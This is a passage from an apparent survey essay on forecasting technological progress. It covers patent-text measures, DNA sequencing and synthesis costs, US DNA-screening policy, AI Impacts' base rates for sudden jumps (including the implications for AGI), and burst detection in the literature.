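Each domain gets a single rate, based on all its patents since 1976. Suppose a domain produced the same number of patents every year for 40 years, with an average centrality of 0.5 for the first 35 years and 0.7 for the last five. The formula would give about 54% for the recent patents alone. But the average across all the patents would be only 0.525, which would raise the domain's estimate from 15% to 18%, a change far too small to notice given the errors above.

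Recalculating the rate using only recent patents would only partly solve the problem. The regression compares different domains with each other, so it does not show that a domain will speed up if its centrality rises. Triulzi and Magee also chose centrality partly because its predictions depended little on the period they used. That is an advantage for estimating a constant rate, but it may make centrality insensitive to the changes a forecaster wants to detect.

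The survey's version of centrality also requires a wait of three years after a patent is granted, while citations accumulate. The version based on cited patents avoids this wait because those patents are older and already have a citation record. Triulzi and colleagues preferred it because some of their domains were young. Singh and colleagues switched to the survey's version because most domains in the full survey are old and that version is easier to calculate and explain.

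Even if every domain improved at a constant rate, the economy could still change suddenly. Supply-Side Liberal argues that users switch to a new technology only once it is clearly better than the old one, because switching is costly. Adoption then rises steeply, even though neither technology's rate of improvement has changed. Improvement rates should therefore help predict such shifts, but the date when one technology overtakes another also depends on their current performance, which the survey doesn't estimate. If a technology starts out a third as good as a rival that has stopped improving, as in the earlier solar example, a K of 15% closes the gap in about seven years. Given the 95% range for that estimate of K, it could take anywhere from two to 26 years.

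### Dating bursts of invention from the text of patents

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure that makes changes over time easier to see. The measure uses the wording of patents instead of citations, which the American patent office has recorded consistently only since 1947. Citations can also link patents that seem unrelated. A patent for a "Method of swinging on a swing", issued to a five-year-old in 2002, has been cited 11 times, including by patents on DNA-binding proteins. Patent examiners added many of these citations. The MIT estimates also rely on citations, but averaging over hundreds of patents removes some of the noise.

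Kelly and colleagues compare the vocabulary of more than nine million patents from 1840 to 2010. They give a word more weight if few earlier patents used it. "Alternating current" therefore counts heavily in Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888, even though thousands of later patents contain the phrase. Each pair of patents gets a similarity score between 0 and 1. A patent's importance is then

q = FS / BS

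FS is a patent's total similarity to patents filed in the following five years, and BS is its total similarity to those filed in the preceding five. A high q means that the patent differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. Elias Howe's sewing machine patent of 1846, for example, had no close predecessors, but 16 closely related patents followed within five years.

The top tenth of patents by this measure count as breakthroughs. An index of breakthroughs per year shows three waves of invention: the mid- to late nineteenth century, the 1920s and 1930s, and the period since 1980. Chemicals and electricity dominate the second wave, which overlaps with the surge in manufacturing productivity that David and Wright describe. The index counts important inventions, but a burst of them need not raise a domain's improvement rate.

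To check their measure, Kelly and colleagues looked up about 250 historically important patents. These ranked above 74% of all patents on average, but pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth. The measure also favours fields in which patenting is becoming more common, because a new patent there will be followed by a larger number of similar ones. Kelly and colleagues give software as an example, so part of the wave since 1980 may reflect changes in patenting habits. This could also inflate the centrality of software patents in the MIT survey, unless comparing them with rewired networks removes the effect.

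FS covers the five years after a patent is filed, so nobody can calculate its full score sooner. That is faster than using prices to confirm a doubling of solar's improvement rate, which would take nine years or more, but it is too slow for a field that makes decades of ordinary progress in a few years. A shorter window would give an earlier answer but miss more inventions whose influence took time to appear. Kelly and colleagues already consider missing such inventions a weakness of the five-year window.

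*Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) tested several ways of measuring how similar two patents are against the opinions of experts and non-experts. Recent language models did significantly better than traditional word-weighting, the family of methods that Kelly and colleagues adapted. These models could make the measure more accurate, but calculating FS would still mean waiting for later patents.

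## DNA sequencing after 2007: a change of pace that related technologies did not match

The MIT method underestimated the pace of genome sequencing even before 2007, when the field began to move several times faster.

Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical units, called bases, in DNA. A human genome has about three billion bases. The best record of sequencing costs comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), an American agency that since 2001 has regularly collected cost reports from the sequencing centres it funds.

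### From $95 million to $525

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, reproduce the whole series, which ends in May 2022 and divides into three periods. NHGRI plots the series beside a version of Moore's law in which the cost halves every two years.

| Period | Cost per genome | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
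| Sept 2001 to Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 0.43 | 35% | 20 months |
| Oct 2007 to Oct 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 1.71 | 82% | 5 months |
| Oct 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $525 | 0.25 | 22% | 33 months |
| Moore's law, for comparison | | 0.35 | 29% | 24 months |

Compared with Moore's law, DNA sequencing improved only slightly faster before 2007, about five times as fast from 2007 to 2011, and more slowly since then. Between 2007 and 2011 it improved at four times its own earlier rate (a compression factor of 4), so the field made 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in four years.

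Sequencing costs fell unevenly in the decade after 2011. They fell by about 16% a year until April 2015, then by two-thirds in a single quarter, when the centres brought in a new high-throughput machine from the manufacturer Illumina. After that they fell by about 13% a year.

The faster fall in sequencing costs after 2007 looks more like a four-year jump than a lasting change of pace. In October 2011, sequencing a genome cost 168 times less than the 2001–2007 trend implied. Costs then fell more slowly than they had before 2007, and by May 2022 the gap had shrunk to a factor of 27.

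There is no later figure on the same basis. According to Front Line Genomics, a trade publication, Illumina claimed in 2024 that it could sequence a genome for as little as $200. But that is a manufacturer's claim, whereas NHGRI's figures come from the accounts of working centres and include labour and overheads.

### A new method, and a new way of counting

Until 2007 the centres used the Sanger method. It copies a piece of DNA many times, stops the copying at different points, and sorts the fragments by length to read the bases. Each capillary, a fine tube in the machine, reads one piece at a time.

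Massively parallel sequencing reads millions of DNA fragments at once. In one version, which NHGRI (2004) described when it funded the work, researchers attach copies of short fragments to magnetic beads and pack millions of beads into a chamber. They then extend all the fragments together and detect each fluorescent base as it is added. This spreads the cost of a run over millions of reads.

The drawback is that the reads are short, at 75 to 150 bases instead of 500 to 600. Short pieces are harder to put in order, so each part of the genome has to be read more often. The number of times is called the coverage. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, explain that NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 for the Sanger method and 30 for most of the newer machines. The calculation is

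cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

In October 2007, sequencing a million bases of DNA cost $397.09, which works out to $7.1 million per genome. Six months later it cost $15.03, or $1.35 million per genome. The cost per million bases had fallen 26-fold, but the cost per genome had fallen only fivefold.

The break also looks more sudden than it was because NHGRI changed which machines it counted. Its figures cover only Sanger machines up to October 2007 and only the newer machines from January 2008. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand date the start of the faster decline to about 2006–2007, when the newer machines came in.

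The type of sequencing being priced also changed. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* notes that the figures since 2008 are for "re-sequencing", in which an existing human genome serves as a guide. Assembling a genome without such a guide could require higher coverage. For most of the period the centres were not sequencing whole human genomes to this standard, so NHGRI extrapolated from the cost of what they did sequence, which included chickens, honeybees and sea urchins.

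These complications matter for dating the change, but they are far too small to account for a 920-fold fall in four years. A surge in spending at the centres did not cause it either, since NHGRI's budget for them was about $124 million in 2007 and $110 million in 2011. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand attribute most of the fall to the machines, and some to economies of scale and better procedures at the centres.

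### What an observer could have known

In 2005, extending the price trend of the previous four years would have produced a forecast of about $800,000 for a genome in October 2011, roughly 100 times the actual figure. Prices over the next two years were an even worse guide. From October 2005 to July 2007 they fell by only 22% a year, more slowly than Moore's law, because easy improvements to the Sanger method were running out and the price series did not yet include its replacement.

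Research grants were more informative. *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* (2004) reported that February that the National Institutes of Health, NHGRI's parent agency, hoped to cut the cost of sequencing a genome by a factor of 10,000 in ten years. In October NHGRI awarded more than $38 million to eleven teams that were to bring the cost down to $100,000 within five years and seven that were to work towards $1,000. Jeffery Schloss, who ran the programme, describes the plan in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* as a hundredfold reduction in five years and another hundredfold five years later.

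A hundredfold reduction in five years means that log cost falls by 0.92 a year. According to NHGRI, costs had fallen more than a hundredfold over the previous ten years, so the agency was openly aiming for about twice the historical pace. The announcement also named the general method that would succeed, and 454 Life Sciences, one of the companies NHGRI funded, made the first of the new machines to enter the cost series.

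The results were mixed:

| Period | Planned reduction | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2004 to Oct 2009 | 100-fold | 263-fold |
| Oct 2009 to Oct 2014 | 100-fold | 12-fold |

The centres' cost per genome fell below $100,000 in the second half of 2009, almost exactly on schedule. It first fell below $1,000 in February 2019, more than four years late.

Agencies set many funding targets that are later forgotten, though, so an observer in 2005 would have needed to know how often such programmes succeed before treating a target as a forecast. The list of grants was also a poor guide to timing. It included several projects on nanopores, tiny holes used to identify bases as DNA passes through them. Schloss dates that idea to 1989 and the first commercial nanopore sequencer to 2015.

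By 2008 the change was obvious to anyone with access to the centres' reports. In the 15 quarters up to October 2007, log cost had fallen by an average of 0.09 a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.09. In the next quarter it fell by 0.85, more than eight standard deviations above that average. One report was enough to detect the change, whereas confirming a doubling of solar's improvement rate would take nine years or more. The public also had a signal in 2008, when NHGRI announced further grants and quoted Schloss as saying that a new generation of technologies was "stepping in front of" the machines that had sequenced the first human genome.

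In 2010, when NHGRI announced that sequencing a genome cost less than $40,000, it was hard to predict when the rapid fall in cost would end. Extending the previous three years' trend from October 2010 would have predicted a cost of about $3 by October 2015, but the actual cost was $1,245. A pause in the decline was not a reliable sign that it was ending, since the cost barely changed between April and October 2010 and then fell by almost three-quarters over the following year.

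### Writing DNA, interpreting it and finding drugs

Laboratories also need to write DNA, or build molecules with a chosen sequence, which companies sell as gene synthesis. There is no official cost series, but as a rough guide, suppliers charged about a dollar a base in 2007 and a little under ten cents a decade later. The natural log of the price therefore fell by about 0.23 a year, equivalent to a 21% annual drop in price. If either price is wrong by a factor of two, the rate would still be between 0.16 and 0.30, slower than Moore's law. Over the same decade, the cost of reading a genome fell by a factor of several thousand.

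The rate of progress in interpretation is harder to measure. Any two copies of the human genome differ at about three million places, and doctors want to know which of these variants matter. NHGRI's cost curve leaves out the cost of identifying and interpreting variants, which was becoming the expensive step. In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis asked whether the $1,000 genome would come with a $100,000 analysis.

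Suppose interpretation costs $1,000 per genome and never gets cheaper. When sequencing cost $7 million, the extra $1,000 would have been negligible. With sequencing at $525, interpretation makes up two-thirds of the total, and halving the price of sequencing would cut that total by only 17%.

By 2019 geneticists had found strong statistical associations between more than 70,000 genetic variants and human traits. But an association does not show what a variant does, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand write that most of the links between genes and health found so far remain poorly understood.

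Clinical use lagged, though there is no single measure of its progress. The FDA did not allow a company to market any of the new sequencers for clinical use until November 2013, almost six years after NHGRI's centres had switched to them. Some laboratories still use capillary machines for individual patients' samples, where quality matters more than volume.

Drug discovery became less productive. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law. The number of drugs approved per dollar fell by about 7% a year, which is equivalent to the cost of each drug rising by about 8% a year. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of research productivity, cites later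 evidence from Scannell that the financial return on health research has also fallen.

The decline in drug output seems to have stopped around 2010, according to a 2020 paper that Scannell co-wrote. Cheap sequencing may have helped companies choose better targets for drugs. Even so, the cost per drug only stabilized, while the cost of sequencing, one of the field's basic tools, fell 920-fold.

### The reverse salient

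In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, the historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a technological system that falls behind the rest and holds the whole back. He borrowed the term from the military, where it means a section of a front line that lags behind the advance on either side. Edison's early power stations, for example, could not send direct current far without heavy losses. Engineers concentrated on that weakness, and when they could not fix it economically within the existing system, others built a rival system around alternating current.

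The term "bottleneck" describes how a process works at one moment. Hughes was interested in how a reverse salient then attracts money and inventors.

Sequencing was itself a reverse salient in the early 2000s. The HapMap project, which catalogued common human variation, sampled more than 250 people. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand estimate that sequencing all of their genomes in full might have cost more than $2.5 billion. The researchers instead sequenced selected parts of the genome and tested a larger group for the variants they found. NHGRI's grants were aimed at the high cost of sequencing, and once they had succeeded, interpreting the sequences became the lagging part.

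The idea of a reverse salient is of limited use for forecasting, because which part of a system is lagging depends on what one wants from the system and is clearer in hindsight. Calling drug discovery a reverse salient of genomics also assumes that the two form one system. Most of the cost of a new drug comes from candidates that fail and from testing candidates in patients, so there was little reason to expect cheap sequencing to lower that cost quickly.

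### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis has legitimate uses throughout biology, but someone could also order the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen. Governments have therefore asked suppliers to screen orders. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order.

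The American government issued its first guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice". *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how companies turned that guidance into industry standards, which they updated in 2017. The government finalised revised guidance in 2023, which was still voluntary.

The first requirement came in April 2024. According to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The framework was based on an executive order by President Biden. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and in May he directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

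They missed the deadline by a wide margin. In June, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the White House science office that more than 400 days had passed and it was unclear whether a new framework existed. Meanwhile, a stricter standard for suppliers was due on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) explained that suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if these do not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the standard was due, the government had still not issued the promised guidance.

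The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's main provisions. Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

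The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for universal screening, considers the system workable but too narrow. The rules apply only to people and organisations that receive federal research money. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and companies that do screen have to compete with it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the rules, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, partly because AI could make dangerous pathogens easier to design.

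Outside the United States, the British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. That would leave out suppliers that don't need the American market. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count.

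Strict rules could also slow down ordinary research. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) list the 2030 goals that they and their colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, have proposed. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, but also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate users to buy.

The United States will have taken 17 years to go from its first voluntary guidance to a fully enforced rule, and the rule will still not cover private buyers. The speed of biotechnology is a poor explanation for this, because the rule governs gene synthesis, which was improving more slowly than computer chips. At the rough rate for 2007–2017, gene synthesis would have become only about 29% cheaper in the 18 months that officials took for a 90-day task. Much of that delay came from a change of president and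 a missed deadline, and it would probably have happened even if the technology had not improved.

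## AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in past technology

The break in sequencing costs took four years to put the field about 12 years ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looks for larger and more sudden jumps across the history of technology. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI. Its researchers, led by Katja Grace, wanted to know how often technologies in general make sudden jumps, so that they could use this base rate as a starting point for judging whether AI might make one. By 2020 they had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

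### How to measure a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected about ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They did not finish examining about fifty of these, often because they could not find data. For each of the others, they chose one or more measures, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day, and collected the record values.

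To size a jump, they worked out how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress. They then subtracted the years that had passed since the previous record. Suppose a measure has grown by 2% a year and suddenly rises eightfold. The step is worth

ln 8 / ln 1.02 ≈ 105 years

If a new record represents 105 years of progress at the previous rate, and the last record was set five years earlier, five of those years were expected, so the jump is 100 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of more than ten years and calls those of at least 100 years "large".

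Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes large jumps much easier to find in slow-moving fields. An eightfold increase equals more than 170 years of progress for hybrid corn but less than six for computer chips. A 100-year jump in transistors per chip would require roughly a six-quadrillion-fold increase.

Estimating the earlier trend required judgement. The researchers usually treated it as a straight line or an exponential curve, and took the average rate between the first and last points of the part of the data that seemed relevant. When progress sped up, they generally waited for two fast steps in a row before adopting the new rate. A researcher then judged whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend. If the old data were too sparse or erratic to tell, they did not count the jump as "robust".

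Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump, for a total of 88 jumps. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both. Those 14 came from just ten events, because one event can produce jumps in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years, as published | Jump in years, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
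| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 | about 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | ship size | about 400 | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 | about 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 | about 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 | about 60 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed across the Atlantic | 351 | about 100 |
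| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 | about 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per unit weight | about 7,000 | about 6,800 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed across the Atlantic | about 500 | about 28 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | superconducting temperature | 140 | about 34 |

The last column recalculates every jump from the same data points, assuming exponential growth. Five of the ten events then amount to well under a century of progress, and the transatlantic flight is borderline. AI Impacts used straight lines because it generally treats a record as linear unless it curves upwards. But anyone who thinks of progress as percentage growth would count only about half as many large jumps.

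### Nuclear weapons

Explosives are measured by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 around the year 800, and the best chemical explosive scored 1.85 in 1942, so the natural logarithm of the score grew by about 0.00115 a year. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, scored about 4,500, a jump equal to ln(4500/1.85) / 0.00115, or about 6,800 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to seven thousand. A straight line through the same points would give nearly four million years. The exact number of years is therefore close to meaningless, but there is a jump under any reasonable trend.

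AI Impacts attributes the jump to physics, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. Spending could also explain it. The United States spent roughly 1% of its 1943 GDP on the bomb over a few years, surely far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A huge budget and a huge natural jump are unlikely to have coincided by chance. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of the jump led to the large budget, because once physicists saw what was possible, there was little point in spending small sums.

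Nuclear weapons did not obviously make explosive power cheaper at first. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. (The TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, so conventional weapons cost more than this.) *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100, killing people with nuclear weapons cost about a tenth as much as killing them by firebombing.

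### A ship five times too big

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. There is no long record of the world's largest ships, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* estimates the earlier trend from the Royal Navy's largest warships, which were almost as big as the largest civilian ships just before Brunel's. Their tonnage rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, about six times the 1855 figure, an increase that would have taken more than 400 years at the earlier rate.

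But the growth in warship size was accelerating, and a hyperbola fits the record better than an exponential curve. Relative to the hyperbola, the jump is only 11 or 13 years. However, the hyperbola implies infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, whereas it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*. Nuño Sempere's independent study, *Discontinuous Progress*, measures ships by length and finds a jump of only about 40 years.

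The ship never filled its holds, and its owners sold it in 1864 after years of losses. Two years later it laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. If shipyards could have built such a ship earlier but nobody wanted one, the old trend reflected demand and was a poor guide to what engineers could build. The same may be true of the trend before the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War. Its shells rose about 25 miles but were small and inaccurate, and its main purpose seems to have been to frighten Parisians.

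### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. For mercury, the first known example, that temperature is 4.2 kelvin, or about −269 °C. Between 1911 and 1986 the highest known temperature for any superconductor rose to 35 kelvin, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic with the formula YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 kelvin. At the earlier average rate, that 58 kelvin increase would have taken 141 years. It came one year after the previous record, so it was 140 years ahead of the trend.

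Physicists had reason to be surprised by the jump, because they understood the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. The 1986 record was a warning, because it came from an unexpected type of material and slightly exceeded that limit. But it was only modestly above the trend, so a forecaster who looked only at record temperatures would have had little reason to treat it as special. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* also finds a lasting speed-up, with the record rising by 5.7 kelvin a year after the jump.

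### Penicillin and the printing press

Grace and her colleagues expected penicillin to have caused a jump in the treatment of syphilis, one of its main early uses. They found no jump in American cases or deaths. Deaths fell steeply, but the fastest fall began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Doctors already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", which was very unpleasant to take. Penicillin seems to have cured few patients whom the older drug would not have cured if they took it, but it was much easier to tolerate. A measure that included how unpleasant treatment was might show more progress. The researchers found no such data, and the rough history they pieced together showed treatment already improving quickly. Not long before, doctors had still used mercury, and some had deliberately infected patients with malaria.

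The printing press sped up growth in book production but did not produce a robust jump. According to AI Impacts, the number of books made per century in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years afterwards, which is 2.4 times as fast. The data points are 50 or 100 years apart, so a sudden jump would be hard to distinguish from noise.

### What the jumps had in common

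Jumps were most common in product features that are desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends measured roughly what a product was for, and they contained two jumps, neither large. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most and find many small ones. The pattern could also come from the data, because a ship's size is easier to look up than its value to its owner.

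Four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic, where distance acts as a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The threshold was even sharper for missiles, because a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and must travel at about 7,000 knots to get across at all. The fastest aircraft in the earlier record flew at 288 knots.

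Grace points out that someone tracking rockets separately could have predicted the missile jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and physics determined how fast a rocket had to go to cross the ocean. Tracking a new technology separately is probably the most useful forecasting method from the investigation, though it requires knowing which technology to watch and what threshold it has to cross.

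AI Impacts did not systematically study whether people at the time foresaw the jumps. Still, as with the grants for DNA sequencing, projects often gave more warning than past records did. Engineers made five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable between 1857 and 1866, and the *Daily Mail* offered a large prize for the first non-stop transatlantic flight. A newspaper reader would have known that both might happen, but not when. The public had less warning of nuclear weapons. Physicists mostly came to consider them plausible from about 1939, only six years before the first bombs, and the Manhattan Project was secret.

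Jumps also tended to accompany speed-ups. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that someone who sees a jump should expect further fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link comes from how jumps are measured. If a field's rate of progress triples and the next record comes five years later, the field has made 15 years' worth of progress at the old rate in five years, which counts as a ten-year jump even though there was no sudden advance.

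### Objections to the count

The researchers went looking for jumps, so they say their figures give at most a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. They may have missed some jumps because they searched only part of the history of some trends, but that is unlikely to outweigh the bias from looking for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* discusses a separate survey of 50 technologies, which found "big" jumps in 12. If a third of those proved large and robust on closer inspection, the share would be 8%, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied. According to a reply in the same discussion, even 8% may be too high.

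The result also depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a 140-character message it was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in ships, but for anything over about 1,400 words a ship was faster. AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by avoiding measures that were obscure or invented to contain a jump. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because after almost any upheaval a historian can find some measure that changed smoothly, as cost per ton of explosive power did in 1945. That measure would have helped a forecaster only if they had known in advance to follow it, and they could not have predicted from it that one aircraft would soon be able to destroy a city.

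The size of a jump also does not indicate its importance. The *Great Eastern* was centuries ahead of its time but changed shipping very little, and penicillin and printing had large effects without a robust jump.

### The base rate, and what it implies for AI

On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. That would imply about a 1% chance per decade for a given trend, though the true figure for an ordinary trend is probably lower because of how the trends were selected. These jumps still accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend, so a forecast that ignores them will occasionally be badly wrong.

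AI Impacts has used such figures to argue that a sudden leap to human-level AI is unlikely. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board) starts from a low default chance, based on about five verified jumps. It then considers reasons why AI might be different and finds them unconvincing, though not decisively so. Its *Locality of AI Transition* calls the base rate "extremely low". By 2020, with ten events confirmed, Grace had concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still uncommon.

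AI's own history gives the argument some support. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was also only a few years ahead, although the trend before it covered just two years. And even if a field is fairly likely to see a jump at some point in its history, one is much less likely to come just as AI reaches human level.

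People who expect sudden progress often cite nuclear weapons, but *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) notes that their analogy is usually with a nuclear pile, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive when it passes a critical size. The history of explosives is not evidence for or against this claim about how AI might behave at a threshold. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* (If Anyone Builds It) makes a broader objection: even if we extrapolate a line correctly, we can't tell from it which point corresponds to a dramatic change in the world. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI would transform society are largely subjective and concern the history and future of technological change. A small example is the choice between a straight line and a curve, which halves the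 number of large jumps.

The base rate is also hard to apply to a field that is already moving quickly. If computer chips improved a thousandfold overnight, the jump would equal only 19 years of progress at the historical rate, so it would not count as large, however disruptive it was.

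## Government programmes that scan papers and patents for fast-growing fields

A base rate can help estimate how often to expect a jump, but not in which field. Performance records can't identify the field either if the technology is so new that nobody has measured it, but its inventors may already be publishing papers and filing patents. American intelligence officials and China's national academy of sciences, among others, have therefore backed searches of this literature for fields that are growing unusually fast.

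### What makes a technology "emerging"

*What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) compares 12 studies that define the term and draws five attributes from them. An emerging technology is radically novel, meaning it performs a function using a different basic principle, as an electric car does compared with a petrol car. It grows quickly relative to other technologies in its area. It is coherent enough for people to treat it as one thing. It could have a prominent impact on the whole economy or on a single area, such as diagnosing one disease. Finally, most of that impact lies in the future, so its effects are uncertain and people may disagree about what the technology is for.

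Nine of the 12 studies mention impact and only three mention growth. Yet researchers probably measure growth most often, because they can count papers but not effects that haven't happened yet.

Even a field's growth is hard to measure early on. Rotolo and colleagues describe a typical course in which a technology is most novel before it starts to grow, and is already becoming less novel by the time papers and patents multiply. Citation maps can reveal a new cluster of work, but only after several years of papers have accumulated.

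Analysts can judge the likely impact of a young technology by reading what people expect of it in news articles and reviews. But its promoters have good reason to exaggerate. Before the launch of the Segway, an electric scooter, press releases claimed that it would "change walking". Rotolo and colleagues also point out that researchers rarely compare technologies that emerged with those that looked promising and then failed. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many false alarms a warning sign would have produced.

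### Telling a burst from a good year

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proposed a way to find "bursts of activity" in a stream of documents, such as papers or emails. His model switches between levels of activity, and a switch to a higher level marks a burst. The full model has no limit on the number of levels, but a simplified version has two.

Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year and a certain term normally appears in 1% of them. During a burst it appears in 2%. If r papers contain the term in a given year, the evidence for a burst is the logarithm of how much more likely that count is at 2% than at 1%:

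r·ln(0.02/0.01) + (1000 − r)·ln(0.98/0.99)

| Year | Papers with the term | Evidence for a burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −3.1 |
| 2 | 12 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 19 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 11 | −2.4 |

The method subtracts a penalty for entering a burst so that it doesn't react to every good year. Suppose this penalty is 4 and there is no penalty for leaving a burst. The evidence in year 3 is too weak to outweigh the penalty, so an analyst at the end of that year would see no burst. A year later the combined evidence is 8.5, and the method now dates the start of the burst to year 3. A chart drawn then would show the burst starting a year before the method could detect it.

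Larger bursts show up sooner. If 30 papers had contained the term in year 3, the evidence would have been 10.9, enough to detect the burst immediately. A higher penalty would reduce false alarms but delay detection of smaller bursts.

### FUSE and the storm forecasters

From 2011 to 2017, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). IARPA hoped to speed up the slow, expert-led search for new technical capabilities. FUSE's basic hypothesis was that emerging technologies leave detectable traces in public papers and patents.

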